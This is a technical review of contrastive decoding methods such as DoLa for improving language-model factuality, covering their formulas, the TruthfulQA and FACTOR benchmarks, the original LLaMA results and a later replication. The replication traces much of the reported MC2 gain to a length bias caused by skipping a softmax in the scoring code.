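# Do factuality gains from contrastive decoding replicate on newer language models?

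## Three ways of decoding by contrast, and the gains first reported

Contrastive decoding is a family of methods for generating text from a language model. At each step, these methods compute two sets of predictions for the next word, one better informed than the other, and favour words whose probability is higher in the better-informed set. Researchers first built them to make text less repetitive and more coherent. From 2023 on, several groups also reported that they make models more factual. This raised hopes of a remedy that needs no retraining for hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce plausible falsehoods. The best-known gains come from one series of models, Meta's first LLaMA release, and largely from one benchmark, TruthfulQA. Whether they carry over to newer models has to be tested, and the answer depends on exactly what the methods compute and what the benchmarks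 measure.

### From probabilities to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these step-by-step probabilities. A decoding method turns the probabilities into text. The simplest, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token, appends it, and repeats. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in the survey *Beyond Tokens* that greedy decoding looks only one step ahead, so it can miss a very probable continuation that begins with a less probable token, and that its text tends to be repetitive. It is still widely used, and studies of factuality usually take it as their baseline.

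The probabilities depend on what training the model has had. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, so experimenters normally put a few sample questions and answers before the real question. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further, usually on human or automated preferences, to follow requests. A reasoning model has learned to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Because contrastive methods start from probabilities that differ among these models, a gain on a base model is weak evidence about the other two.

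### Contrast between models and between inputs

The idea began with two separate models. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, paired a large model with a small one from the same family, for example OPT-13B (13 billion parameters) with OPT-125M (125 million). Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones do. A token that both models favour may owe its probability to a bad habit they share, whereas a token that only the large model favours more likely reflects something the small one never learned. Write S(x) for the probability of token x under the stronger model and W(x) for its probability under the weaker. The score for model contrast is then the logarithm of their ratio:

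score(x) = log S(x) − log W(x)

Li and colleagues judged the results on fluency, coherence and variety, not factual accuracy. In their opening example, however, the method ranked the correct date "1961" above the repetitive "Hawaii", although the large model gave "1961" a probability of only 0.1.

The ratio alone is unreliable because it ignores how probable a token was in the first place. In the same example, the token "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the large model and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the small one, yet it had the highest contrast of any token. The ratio can also give a correct token too low a score when both models are confident in it. After the fragment "unic", both models gave "orn" (as in "unicorn") a probability near 0.99, so the ratio was close to one and the token scored almost nothing.

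Li and colleagues dealt with both failures through a plausibility threshold, α. Before contrasting, the program keeps a token only if

S(x) ≥ α × (the highest probability of any token under the stronger model)

With α set to 0.1, a token remains a candidate only if it has at least a tenth of the top token's probability. "NetMessage" falls far below that threshold and is excluded. After "unic", "orn" has a probability of 0.99, so no other token can reach the threshold. "Orn" is then the only candidate, and the contrast cannot change the choice.

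A gentler version keeps the stronger model's own probability in the calculation. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, introduced a contrast weight, β, that sets how strongly the weaker prediction counts against a token. Among the tokens that pass the threshold, the new probability is

P(x) ∝ S(x) × (S(x) / W(x))^β

where ∝ means "proportional to", since the program must rescale the values to add up to one. With β at zero the formula gives back the ordinary prediction. As β grows without limit, the winning token becomes the one with the largest ratio, which is the rule of 2022. O'Brien and Lewis mostly used 0.5. Papers often write the same thing in terms of logits, the raw scores that a model produces before the softmax, the function that exponentiates the scores and rescales them into probabilities. In that notation the new logit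 is (1 + β) times the stronger model's logit minus β times the weaker model's.

Input contrast needs only one model, which the program runs twice. In context-aware decoding, the method of Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, the first run has a document in the prompt and the second does not. With D(x) for the probability given the document and N(x) for the probability without it,

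P(x) ∝ D(x) × (D(x) / N(x))^β

In their example, they asked LLaMA how many football World Cups Argentina has won. The model's training data stop before the 2022 win, and it answered "Two" even with an up-to-date document in the prompt. Suppose, with invented figures, that the document raises the probability of "Three" from 0.05 to 0.35 and lowers that of "Two" from 0.70 to 0.45. Greedy decoding would still choose "Two". With β at 1, the contrast reverses the order, giving "Three" 0.89 and "Two" 0.11.

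Shi and colleagues write α for what is here β, which often causes confusion. Their formula has no plausibility threshold, but keeping D(x) in the product gives some protection, because a token with a tiny probability needs an enormous ratio to get the highest weight. At β = 1, even "NetMessage", with its ratio of nearly 40,000, would have a weight of about 0.0001. Input contrast improves agreement with the document, which amounts to factual accuracy only when the document is right.

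### Layer contrast and DoLa

In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) took the weaker predictor from inside the model itself. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, processes text through a stack of layers, 32 in LLaMA-7B and 80 in LLaMA-65B. Normally only the last layer's result passes through the output matrix, which converts it into scores for the vocabulary. Sending a middle layer's result through the same matrix, a technique known as the logit lens, shows what the model would have predicted if it had stopped at that layer.

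The case for subtracting such an early prediction rests on the view that factual knowledge emerges mainly in later layers. Earlier research had loosely associated lower layers with grammar and higher ones with meaning and facts. On this view, an early layer can already predict the kind of word that fits, such as a city in Washington State, and later layers identify which city is the capital. In an example from Chuang and colleagues, the probability of Seattle stays much the same from layer to layer, while that of Olympia, the right answer, rises towards the end.

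Write F(x) for the final layer's probability and E(x) for that of the earlier, "premature" layer. DoLa scores a token as

score(x) = log F(x) − log E(x), if F(x) ≥ α × (the highest probability in the final layer)

and excludes every other token. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The threshold is the one from Li and colleagues, again at 0.1, and there is no contrast weight to choose.

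The premature layer can change from one token to the next. DoLa picks the candidate whose predictions differ most from those of the final layer, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions F and E with average M = (F + E)/2, this is

JSD(F, E) = ½ Σ F(x) log(F(x)/M(x)) + ½ Σ E(x) log(E(x)/M(x))

with both sums running over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions agree and reaches its maximum, log 2, when they have no token in common. The candidates are the even-numbered layers within one range, or bucket, which the experimenters select for each task on validation data.

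Chuang and colleagues supported the rule with measurements on LLaMA-7B. When the model wrote that Wole Soyinka won the Nobel Prize in 1986, the divergence from the final layer stayed high into the upper layers at the name and the date, but nearly vanished by the middle layers at words such as "was" and "the". On 3,250 examples from a data set with labelled names, the layer that diverged most from the final one was the bottom layer for about 76 per cent of ordinary tokens but only 36 per cent of tokens in names. For names, it was more often in the upper half. These results fit the claim that something specific happens in the late layers when a model produces a name, but they do not establish that the late change is towards the truth.

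Suppose the final layer gives Seattle a probability of 0.45 and Olympia 0.40, while the premature layer gives them 0.40 and 0.05. Greedy decoding outputs Seattle. Subtracting the premature layer's log probabilities from the final layer's gives the logarithm of the ratio of final to premature probability. That ratio is 0.45/0.40 = 1.125 for Seattle and 0.40/0.05 = 8 for Olympia. The softmax undoes the logarithm and divides each ratio by their sum, 9.125, which gives Olympia a probability of 0.88 and Seattle 0.12.

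Now suppose a stray token, such as a fragment of an unrelated word, has a probability of 0.01 in the final layer and 0.0001 in the premature one, a ratio of 100. Without a threshold, it would take 92 per cent of the probability after the contrast, and the answer would be gibberish. With α at 0.1, the cut-off is a tenth of 0.45, or 0.045, so the stray token is excluded before the contrast begins.

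DoLa promotes tokens whose probability rises in the later layers, whether or not they are true. If the later layers had raised a popular misconception from 0.05 to 0.40, DoLa would have promoted it just as strongly. Chuang and colleagues concede that the method cannot correct misinformation a model picked up in training. The method depends on their assumption that what gains probability in later layers is generally more accurate than what earlier layers favored, which may be true of some models but not others.

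### What the benchmarks count

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a benchmark of 817 questions, in 38 categories, that some people would answer falsely because of a mistaken belief. One asks what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot, and GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, replied that they may develop arthritis. Lin, Hilton and Evans tested a first batch of questions on GPT-3, discarded those it consistently answered correctly, and kept 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380. The benchmark therefore measures resistance to common misconceptions, with questions aimed at GPT-3, and reveals little about how many obscure facts a model knows.

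In the free-form version, the model writes an answer, and a judge decides whether it is true and whether it is informative. An answer such as "I have no comment" counts as true, since it asserts nothing false, but not as informative. A model that refused every question would therefore get a perfect score for truth. To prevent this, the truthful-and-informative score counts only answers that are both. Lin and colleagues judged the answers by hand. They also fine-tuned a GPT-3 model to predict the verdicts on truth, and it was 90 to 96 per cent accurate on answers from models whose answers were not in its training data. Chuang and colleagues used automatic judges of this type.

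The multiple-choice version scores the probabilities the model assigns to a fixed set of true and false answers, rather than text it writes. *CHAIR* (2025) defines the three scores used. MC1 is the share of questions on which the best true answer scores above every false one. MC2 is the share of total probability that goes to the true answers. MC3 is the share of true answers that score above every false answer, averaged over questions. MC1 comes closest to an ordinary exam mark, and *No One Size Fits All* (2026) describes it as choosing the single true option out of four or five.

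The three metrics don't always change together. Suppose a question has two true answers with relative probabilities of 20 and 10, and two false ones with 15 and 5. The most probable answer is true, so the question counts as a success for MC1. MC2 is 30/50, or 0.60. Only one of the two true answers beats both false ones, so MC3 is 0.50. Squaring all four numbers exaggerates the differences but keeps the order the same. MC1 and MC3 don't change, while MC2 rises to 0.67. A method can therefore raise MC2 just by exaggerating the differences between probabilities, without moving any true answer above a false one.

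FACTOR tests facts in running prose. To build it, Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, took sentences from documents and had a language model write three slightly altered, false variants of each. For example, one variant changes the year a man became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu from 1985 to 1987. The model under test is given the preceding text and passes if it assigns the original sentence the highest average log-probability per token. Guessing would score 25 per cent. The Wikipedia set has 2,994 examples and the news set has 1,036. Both are larger than TruthfulQA, and neither is about popular misconceptions.

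*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) evaluates long answers that a model writes itself. It breaks the text into short statements with one piece of information each and computes the share that a reference source supports. If Wikipedia supports 18 of the 30 statements in a biography, the biography scores 60 per cent. A model's score is the average over the prompts it answers. In the paper's human evaluation, ChatGPT scored 58 per cent on biographies and declined about 14 per cent of the requests. Min and colleagues stress that the measure ignores omissions. A model can improve its score by writing less or refusing hard cases, so a change in decoding that shortens answers may look like a gain in accuracy. DoLa's first evaluation did not include FActScore.

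### What DoLa achieved in 2023

Chuang and colleagues ran DoLa on the four base models of the first LLaMA series. Besides TruthfulQA and FACTOR, they used StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several steps of reasoning. Each cell below gives the percentage score under ordinary decoding, then with DoLa.

| Score | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-33B | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA MC1 | 25.6 → 32.2 | 28.3 → 28.9 | 31.7 → 30.5 | 30.8 → 31.1 |
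| TruthfulQA MC2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 46.9 → 64.6 |
| TruthfulQA MC3 | 19.2 → 32.1 | 20.8 → 34.8 | 24.2 → 34.0 | 22.7 → 34.3 |
| Free-form: truthful | 30.4 → 42.1 | 38.8 → 48.8 | 62.5 → 56.4 | 50.2 → 54.3 |
| Free-form: truthful and informative | 26.9 → 40.8 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 34.8 → 49.2 |
| Free-form: refusals | 2.9 → 0.6 | 6.7 → 2.1 | 38.1 → 8.2 | 19.1 → 4.8 |
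| FACTOR, news | 58.3 → 62.0 | 61.1 → 62.5 | 63.8 → 65.4 | 63.6 → 66.2 |
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | 58.6 → 62.2 | 62.6 → 66.2 | 69.5 → 70.3 | 72.2 → 72.4 |
| StrategyQA | 60.1 → 64.1 | 66.6 → 67.6 | 69.9 → 72.1 | 70.5 → 72.9 |

DoLa became known for its large gains. MC2 rose by 23 points for the 7B model, in a version of the code that leaves out the final softmax, and the truthful-and-informative score rose by 12 to 17 points across the four model sizes. DoLa lengthened decoding time by only 1 to 8 per cent.

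The MC1 results are far less impressive. The score rose by 6.6 points at 7B and 0.6 at 13B, fell by 1.2 at 33B, and rose by 0.3 at 65B. On 817 questions, a score near 30 per cent has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the last three changes are hard to tell from noise. Chuang and colleagues attribute the dip at 33B to MC1 being a winner-takes-all score, which fluctuates more than the other two. That is a reasonable partial explanation, but a method that makes models much more likely to prefer the truth should also rank the best true answer first more often, and there is little sign that it did above 7B.

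Part of the free-form gains came from fewer refusals. At 33B, where the truthful-and-informative score improved most, the share of truthful answers fell from 62.5 to 56.4 per cent. Ordinary decoding had produced "I have no comment" on 38 per cent of the questions, and DoLa cut that to 8 per cent. The model answered far more questions, many of them correctly, but it also made more false statements. At 7B and 13B, refusals were rare to begin with and the share of truthful answers rose by 10 to 12 points, which is much better evidence of fewer falsehoods. The 65B model falls in between, with truthful answers up 4 points and refusals down 14.

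The improvements outside TruthfulQA were modest. The paper reports a gain of 2 to 4 per cent on FACTOR, but its results range from 0.2 to 3.7 points, and the gain on the Wikipedia set nearly disappears as the models grow. StrategyQA improved by 1 to 4 points, with no clear trend by size. These smaller gains may well be more informative, because nobody designed these tasks around a particular model's errors.

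### What a replication has to vary

Chuang's code page for *DoLa* lists only the first LLaMA series as supported. The paper also tests two models from other families, with opposite results. On MPT-7B, a base model from MosaicML, DoLa raised the truthful-and-informative score from 26.6 to 46.0. On GPT-2 Medium, which has 335 million parameters, it improved nothing and lowered accuracy on the FACTOR news set from 41.0 to 22.2. Chuang and colleagues suspect that such a small model contains too few facts to keep its layers distinct. If they are right, size affects DoLa's gains among small models, and the shrinking gains on Wikipedia suggest that it may do so among large ones too.

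The original comparison did not test the effect of training stage, because every model in the main results was a base model. Instruction tuning could remove the errors that DoLa corrects or change how predictions develop through the layers, so its effect has to be tested. The choice of benchmark matters because TruthfulQA rewards avoiding common myths, while FACTOR and FActScore reward getting particular details right. Scoring matters too, since a replication that reports only MC2, or truthfulness without refusals, could support almost any conclusion. The settings also matter, including the bucket, the threshold, and the penalty on repeated words that Chuang and colleagues added when generating text with DoLa.

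*Steering off Course* (2025) examined DoLa and two other techniques for altering a model's behaviour without retraining it, and found all three "extremely brittle across models and tasks". It recommends testing on a wide range of models and tasks, because the same method may affect even very similar models quite differently.

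## Re-running layer contrast on other base models

The claim that DoLa is brittle rests on experiments with ten base models, which Patrick Queiroz Da Silva, Hari Sethuraman and three colleagues published in *Steering off Course* (proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, July 2025). One of the ten is LLaMA-7B, so that part of the study repeats the original experiment. Chuang and colleagues had not tried the other nine: Llama 2 at 7B and 70B and Llama 3 at 8B and 70B, all from Meta; Pythia 6.9B, from the research group EleutherAI; Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral AI; OLMo 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI; and Qwen 2 at 7B and 72B, from Alibaba. The newest date from 2024. Below, "Llama 1" refers to Meta's first LLaMA series.

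The team used two of the original tests, the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and the news set of FACTOR. They left out free-form TruthfulQA because its usual judge, a fine-tuned GPT-3 model, ran on a service OpenAI no longer offers. For each model they searched over buckets and thresholds and reported the combination with the highest MC1 on TruthfulQA or the highest accuracy on FACTOR. Chuang and colleagues had chosen the bucket on one half of the questions and tested it on the other. Da Silva and colleagues describe no such split, and choosing settings on the test questions tends to inflate a method's scores. The gains they found may therefore be slightly too large, which strengthens their finding where the method brought no gain.

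### Results by model

Each cell gives the percentage score under ordinary scoring, then the score with DoLa at its best setting. The figures come from the paper's main results, which apply a softmax after the contrast.

| Model | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 | FACTOR, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 19 → 28 | 58 → 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 18 → 23 | 51 → 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 21 → 21 | 72 → 73 |
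| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 24 → 24 | 76 → 76 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 24 → 24 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 19 → 19 | 67 → 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 30 → 30 | 69 → 68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 27 → 27 | 83 → 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 28 → 28 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 33 → 30 | 82 → 82 |

A second team largely reproduced DoLa's original result on Llama 1 7B. MC1 rose by 6 points, as it had in 2023, and FACTOR rose by 4. A 6-point gain on 817 questions is hard to attribute to chance. The exception was MC2, which rose by 11 points instead of the 23 that DoLa became known for.

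Pythia is the only other model with a clear gain, and only on TruthfulQA. All its scores on that benchmark rose, MC2 by 15 points, but its FACTOR score fell by 3 points even with a threshold. The TruthfulQA gains came without a threshold, and in that setting the FACTOR score fell much further. With the premature layer chosen from the lower half of the stack, it was 28 per cent, where guessing would score 25. A change that made Pythia so much worse at telling a true sentence from a slightly altered one can hardly have brought out its factual knowledge in general.

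DoLa changed no score by more than a point on either benchmark for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral and OLMo. For MC1 and FACTOR, these are the most favourable figures the team could find. Higher thresholds raised MC2, by as much as 11 points on OLMo, but lowered MC1 and MC3. The best threshold for MC1 was zero on all four models. At 0.1, the value Chuang and colleagues name, each model lost between 0.7 and 2.8 points on MC1.

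Qwen 2 72B, the strongest of the ten models on TruthfulQA under ordinary scoring, lost the most. Part of its 17-point drop on MC2 comes from choosing settings by MC1, since the drop was 3 points at a threshold of 0.1. But every setting the team tried on this model lowered all three TruthfulQA scores. On FACTOR, scores for models larger than 8B rose or fell by about a point at most, which is roughly the standard error for 1,036 examples.

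Some of the baselines are uncertain. For Qwen 2 7B, the baseline MC1 is 39 per cent in the main results but 35.5 in a more detailed appendix table. DoLa scored 37.3 in both, so it either lost or gained about 2 points. A loss is more likely, because the main results are probably right and the appendix baseline looks like a copying error. The appendix table's three baseline figures for this model (35.50, 49.35 and 28.40) are identical to DoLa's scores with the lower half of the layers as its bucket.

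The main results and the appendix also disagree on the two 70B Llama models. For Llama 3 70B, the main results show no change, but the appendix shows losses of 1.5 to 2.4 points on the three TruthfulQA scores. For Llama 2 70B, the main results show a 3-point loss on MC1, while the appendix shows a 1-point loss on MC1 and gains of 1 to 2 points on MC2 and MC3. DoLa does not raise MC1 on any model larger than 8B in either set of figures.

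### How longer answers gained an advantage

The halved gain on MC2 comes from a single step in the scoring. A program scores every token in the listed answers and adds up the scores for each answer. Under ordinary scoring, a token's score is the logarithm of its probability, which is never above zero, so each extra token lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* says this tends to penalise longer answers, and that the usual remedy, dividing by length, often over-corrects and favours them.

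DoLa's final softmax produces probabilities, and a program should add up their logarithms. For multiple-choice TruthfulQA only, Chuang and colleagues skipped the softmax and added up the raw contrast scores instead. They disclose this in an appendix, where they report that it improved the results and that they had not seen the same effect on other data sets, but they do not explain why it helped.

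The answer lies in how raw scores add up. Take an answer of n tokens with scores s₁ to sₙ, and add a constant c to the score of every token. The total becomes

(s₁ + c) + (s₂ + c) + … + (sₙ + c) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) + c × n

so the answer gains c times its length. If a rival answer has m tokens, the gap between the two shifts by c × (n − m). A positive c therefore favours whichever answer is longer, true or false. With a softmax the constant would have had no effect, because it multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by the same factor:

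e^(s + c) / Σ e^(s + c) = (e^c × e^s) / (e^c × Σ e^s) = e^s / Σ e^s

In an invented example, a false answer of 5 tokens scores −6 in total and a true answer of 9 tokens scores −9, so the false answer wins. Adding 2 to every token's score raises the false answer to 4 and the true answer to 9. The true answer now wins because it is longer, although the model's predictions have not changed. If the false answer had been the longer one, the same bonus would have favored it.

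Leaving out DoLa's softmax has just this effect, except that the bonus varies from one position to the next. Write F(w) and E(w), as before, for the probabilities of a token w in the final and the premature layer, and Z for the sum of the ratios F(w)/E(w) over all the tokens that pass the threshold. The softmax divides each ratio by Z, so the proper score for a token x is

log F(x) − log E(x) − log Z

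and a program that stops before the softmax gives every token an extra log Z. With no threshold, this amount is never negative. No probability exceeds one, so each ratio F(w)/E(w) is at least as large as F(w), and the values of F(w) add up to one.

The bonus can also be very large. If the premature layer spread its probability evenly over Llama 1's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each ratio would be 32,000 times F(w), Z would be 32,000, and log Z would be about 10.4. The raw score of an answer would then equal its ordinary log-probability plus 10.4 for every token. Real premature layers don't spread probability perfectly evenly, but the example shows that a layer with no information can still change the ranking of answers purely because they differ in length.

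Da Silva and colleagues found that the raw contrast scores were all positive. To show how far answer length alone could raise the results, they used the final layer's ordinary logits, with no contrast between layers. They shifted these logits so that the smallest was zero, added 20 to each, and summed them over the answer without a softmax. The table gives MC2 under four kinds of scoring for the seven models whose baselines are the same throughout the paper.

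| Model | Ordinary | DoLa with softmax | DoLa without softmax | Length bonus, no DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 40.6 | 52.0 | 61.8 | 61.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 37.2 | 52.5 | 59.7 | 58.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.4 | 43.9 | 62.4 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.8 | 48.8 | 63.4 | 64.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 62.8 | 64.3 |
| OLMo 7B | 39.6 | 39.5 | 61.2 | 51.9 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 62.6 | 46.0 | 57.0 | 68.0 |

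On Llama 1 7B, the length bonus alone raised MC2 from 41 to 62 per cent, as much as DoLa did without its softmax. The team chose a bonus of 20 because it raised the scores most, so the match shows only that a length bonus can produce a gain of this size. Comparing DoLa with and without the softmax gives stronger evidence. Without it, as in the original scoring code, DoLa appeared to add between 14 and 22 points to MC2 on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral and OLMo, which would have looked like a successful replication. With the softmax, practically all of that gain vanished.

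Such a length bonus raises TruthfulQA scores because the longest answer is true for many questions, so the gain is not evidence of better judgement. On Qwen 2 72B, the bonus raised MC2 by 5 points but lowered MC1 by 4, meaning that the model ranked the best true answer first less often. Ordinary scoring penalises long answers, and some of the gain from the bonus may have come from cancelling that penalty. A fair comparison must treat length the same way on both sides, which the original comparison of raw contrast scores with log-probabilities did not do.

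In the appendix to the original paper, Chuang and colleagues report the same drop when the softmax is restored on Llama 1 7B. DoLa's MC2 falls from 63.8 to 52.2, MC3 from 32.1 to 28.2, and MC1 only from 32.2 to 31.9. Half the gain on MC2 was therefore an effect of the scoring, while most of the gain on MC3 and nearly all of the gain on MC1 survive. Da Silva and colleagues' re-run gave an almost identical MC2 of 52.0, but with no threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, their MC2 for the same model and bucket was only 44. The original multiple-choice runs may have used a different threshold from the one the paper states.

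Chuang and colleagues give corrected scores only for the 7B model, and the re-run did not include the larger models in the series. There are therefore no corrected figures for the MC2 gains of 13 to 22 points first reported for Llama 1 at 13B, 33B and 65B. MC1 is the only multiple-choice score that the flaw affects little at 7B, and layer contrast hardly changed it at the three larger sizes.

The flaw does not affect the original FACTOR results, because they were computed with the softmax. Omitting it would have mattered less there anyway, because FACTOR's false sentences are small edits of the true one. The competing answers therefore have similar lengths, and a per-token bonus nearly cancels out.

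*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, by the benchmark's creators, addresses a separate weakness of the multiple-choice version that models might exploit to inflate their scores. Models performed much the same on a new version without this weakness, so the creators concluded that past results were probably valid. That conclusion does not cover DoLa's scores, because DoLa's advantage came from the evaluation code and not from anything the models had learned to exploit. As of November 2025, Chuang had posted no reply to the re-run on the main page of the project's code.

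### Truth and informativeness in free-form answers

The length problem does not affect DoLa's free-form results. Greedy decoding compares candidate tokens at one position at a time and never sums scores over answers of different lengths. Adding a constant to every candidate's score, or applying a softmax, does not change which token ranks first. The gains of 12 to 17 points in the truthful-and-informative score therefore need a separate explanation, and the re-run could not test them because it had no judge.

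Those gains may come from the model answering more of the questions, getting more of its answers right, or both. Chuang and colleagues report enough figures to separate the two effects. The first row of the table is taken directly from their results, and the other two are calculated from their figures. The second row shows informative answers that were not true, and the third shows the share of informative answers that were true. Each cell gives the result for ordinary decoding, followed by the result for DoLa.

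| Percentage | Llama 1 7B | Llama 1 13B | Llama 1 33B | Llama 1 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative answers | 96.3 → 98.3 | 93.6 → 94.9 | 69.0 → 92.4 | 84.5 → 94.7 |
| Informative but false | 69.4 → 57.5 | 61.2 → 50.3 | 37.3 → 43.3 | 49.7 → 45.5 |
| True, among informative answers | 27.9 → 41.5 | 34.6 → 47.0 | 45.9 → 53.1 | 41.2 → 52.0 |

At 7B and 13B, nearly all of the gain comes from more answers being true. The models already gave informative answers to more than 90% of questions, and the share of those answers that were true rose by 12 to 14 percentage points.

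On the 33B model, by contrast, truthful answers became rarer while informative ones rose from 69.0 to 92.4 per cent, and the model gave false information on 43 per cent of the questions, up from 37. The truthful-and-informative score still rose by 17.4 points, the largest free-form gain on Llama 1. This score is the share of informative answers multiplied by their accuracy, meaning the share of them that are true, so the gain can be split between the two. The increase in informative answers, multiplied by the average accuracy before and after, contributes 11.6 points. The increase in accuracy, multiplied by the average share of informative answers, contributes 5.8. Two thirds of the gain therefore came from answering more often, compared with one third at 65B.

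At 33B, DoLa answered more often, for a net gain of 23.4 informative answers per hundred questions, of which 17.4 were true. That is worthwhile for someone who wants an answer and can check it, but not for someone who would rather have no answer than a wrong one.

Two of the paper's examples, both from the 33B model, show the two effects. When asked when the signing of the Declaration of Independence officially took place, the model gave 4 July 1776 under ordinary decoding and the correct date, 2 August, with DoLa. For a question about the effects of red shoes, ordinary decoding produced a "no comment" response, while DoLa produced the answer that red shoes make it harder to hide, which the judge marked as informative and false.

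It is not known why DoLa reduces refusals, but two possible explanations do not involve the model's knowledge of the subject. The prompt contains the phrase "I have no comment", so the model can produce it by copying. Chuang and colleagues observed that in Llama 1 7B, the middle layers tend to settle tokens copied from the input. DoLa's contrast favors tokens that change in late layers, so it would work against copied tokens whether or not a factual answer was available. The repetition penalty they used with DoLa could have the same effect if it counted words in the prompt.

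The best sign that the free-form gains extend beyond Meta's models is the original paper's test on MPT-7B, in which the share of truthful answers rose from 37.3 to 53.4 per cent. Refusals count as truthful, so a drop in refusals could not have caused the rise, and the model must have made fewer false statements. Changes on other benchmarks were smaller. Scores rose by 1.1 points on FACTOR's news set, 3.3 on its Wikipedia set and 0.8 on StrategyQA, while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 8.3 to 8.0. MPT-7B is a single model from 2023, and the people who devised the method ran the test.

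### Why the contrast might fail

Da Silva and colleagues trace the failures to the assumption that a model's knowledge of a fact builds up gradually across layers. They used the logit lens on TruthfulQA to measure the probabilities of the correct answer, the incorrect answer, and the top-ranked token at each layer. Both answers stayed improbable through the earlier layers, then began to rise at the same layer. Because an early layer gives both answers the same low probability, subtracting its predictions does not help separate them.

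DoLa ranks answers by the ratio of their final probability to their early-layer probability. Suppose a wrong answer has a final probability of 0.40 and the right one 0.35, and an early layer gives each of them 0.001. The ratios are 400 and 350, so the wrong answer still wins. DoLa can reverse the order only if the early layer already gives the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one, as it did with Seattle and Olympia in the example that motivated the method. DoLa will correct few errors if models seldom behave this way.

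If the premature layer gives every token the same probability, DoLa without a threshold has no effect. Each ratio is then the final probability times the same constant, which the softmax cancels, leaving the ordinary probabilities. The results for Llama 3 8B, Mistral and OLMo look very much like this. At the settings with the best MC1, their scores with DoLa are within 0.3 points of the baseline on MC1, MC2 and MC3. A method that shuffled the answers at random would sometimes get the same total, but it would be unlikely to do so in all nine comparisons. An uninformative premature layer is therefore a good explanation of why DoLa had no effect on these models.

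The joint rise of right and wrong answers does not explain the whole pattern. *Steering off Course* describes it as common to the models in its plots, including Llama 1 and Pythia, where DoLa did raise TruthfulQA scores, so it cannot be what separates successes from failures. It also does not explain the losses on Qwen 2 72B, because subtracting a layer without information should leave scores unchanged. Finally, it concerns early layers, whereas the original TruthfulQA experiments drew the premature layer from the upper half of the stack or higher, where right and wrong answers may already have diverged. *Steering off Course* also tested upper layers and found no better results, which the joint rise does not explain.

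The original paper gives another reason to doubt that its gains on TruthfulQA came from a fact emerging over the layers. Chuang and colleagues tried contrasting only with layer 0, the word embeddings, which represent each token before any layer has combined it with the rest of the text. Layer 0 therefore can't hold a plausible wrong answer for later layers to correct. Yet on Llama 1 7B this version scored 31.6 on MC1 and 61.7 on MC2, against 32.2 and 63.8 for full DoLa, and at 65B the two were even closer on MC1. These scores were computed without the softmax, so the length bonus probably explains much of the agreement on MC2. On MC3, which the team used to choose its buckets, full DoLa led by 2 to 5 points, so the choice of layer may still matter somewhat.

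Da Silva and colleagues looked for differences between models with a measure they call apathy. A transformer carries a running vector from layer to layer, and each component adds its own output to it. With r for the running vector and h for the addition,

A(r, h) = (1 + cos θ) × (‖r‖ − ‖h‖)

where θ is the angle between the two and the double bars denote length. A high value means that the running vector is much longer than what the component adds and points roughly the same way, so the addition changes little. Some models stay at low apathy for more layers than others, and the layer at which it begins to rise seems to coincide with the one at which the answers become more probable. The observation confirms that models settle on their predictions at different depths. It does not predict which of them will benefit from DoLa.

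Architecture is unlikely to explain why DoLa helps some models and not others. Llama 1 7B and Llama 2 7B both have 32 layers, 32 attention heads per layer, vectors of the same size and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, yet DoLa added 6 points to MC1 on Llama 1 and nothing on Llama 2. The main differences the team lists are that Llama 2 has a longer context window and was trained on twice as much text. The team also found no architectural feature across the other models that correlated with whether DoLa helped. A weak starting point isn't enough to explain the gains either, because OLMo started with nearly the same scores as Llama 1 7B on all three TruthfulQA measures and gained nothing.

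The two models with gains were both trained on comparatively little text. EleutherAI trained Pythia on 300 billion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 1 7B on about 1 trillion. Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion, OLMo on 2.75 trillion, Qwen 2 on at least 7 trillion and Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion, while Mistral's total is not public. Da Silva and colleagues suggest that the amount of training may affect how readable a model's inner workings are. If so, DoLa would help even less on later models, which tend to be trained on still more text. But only two models showed gains, and the models differ in training data, date and developer as well as token count.

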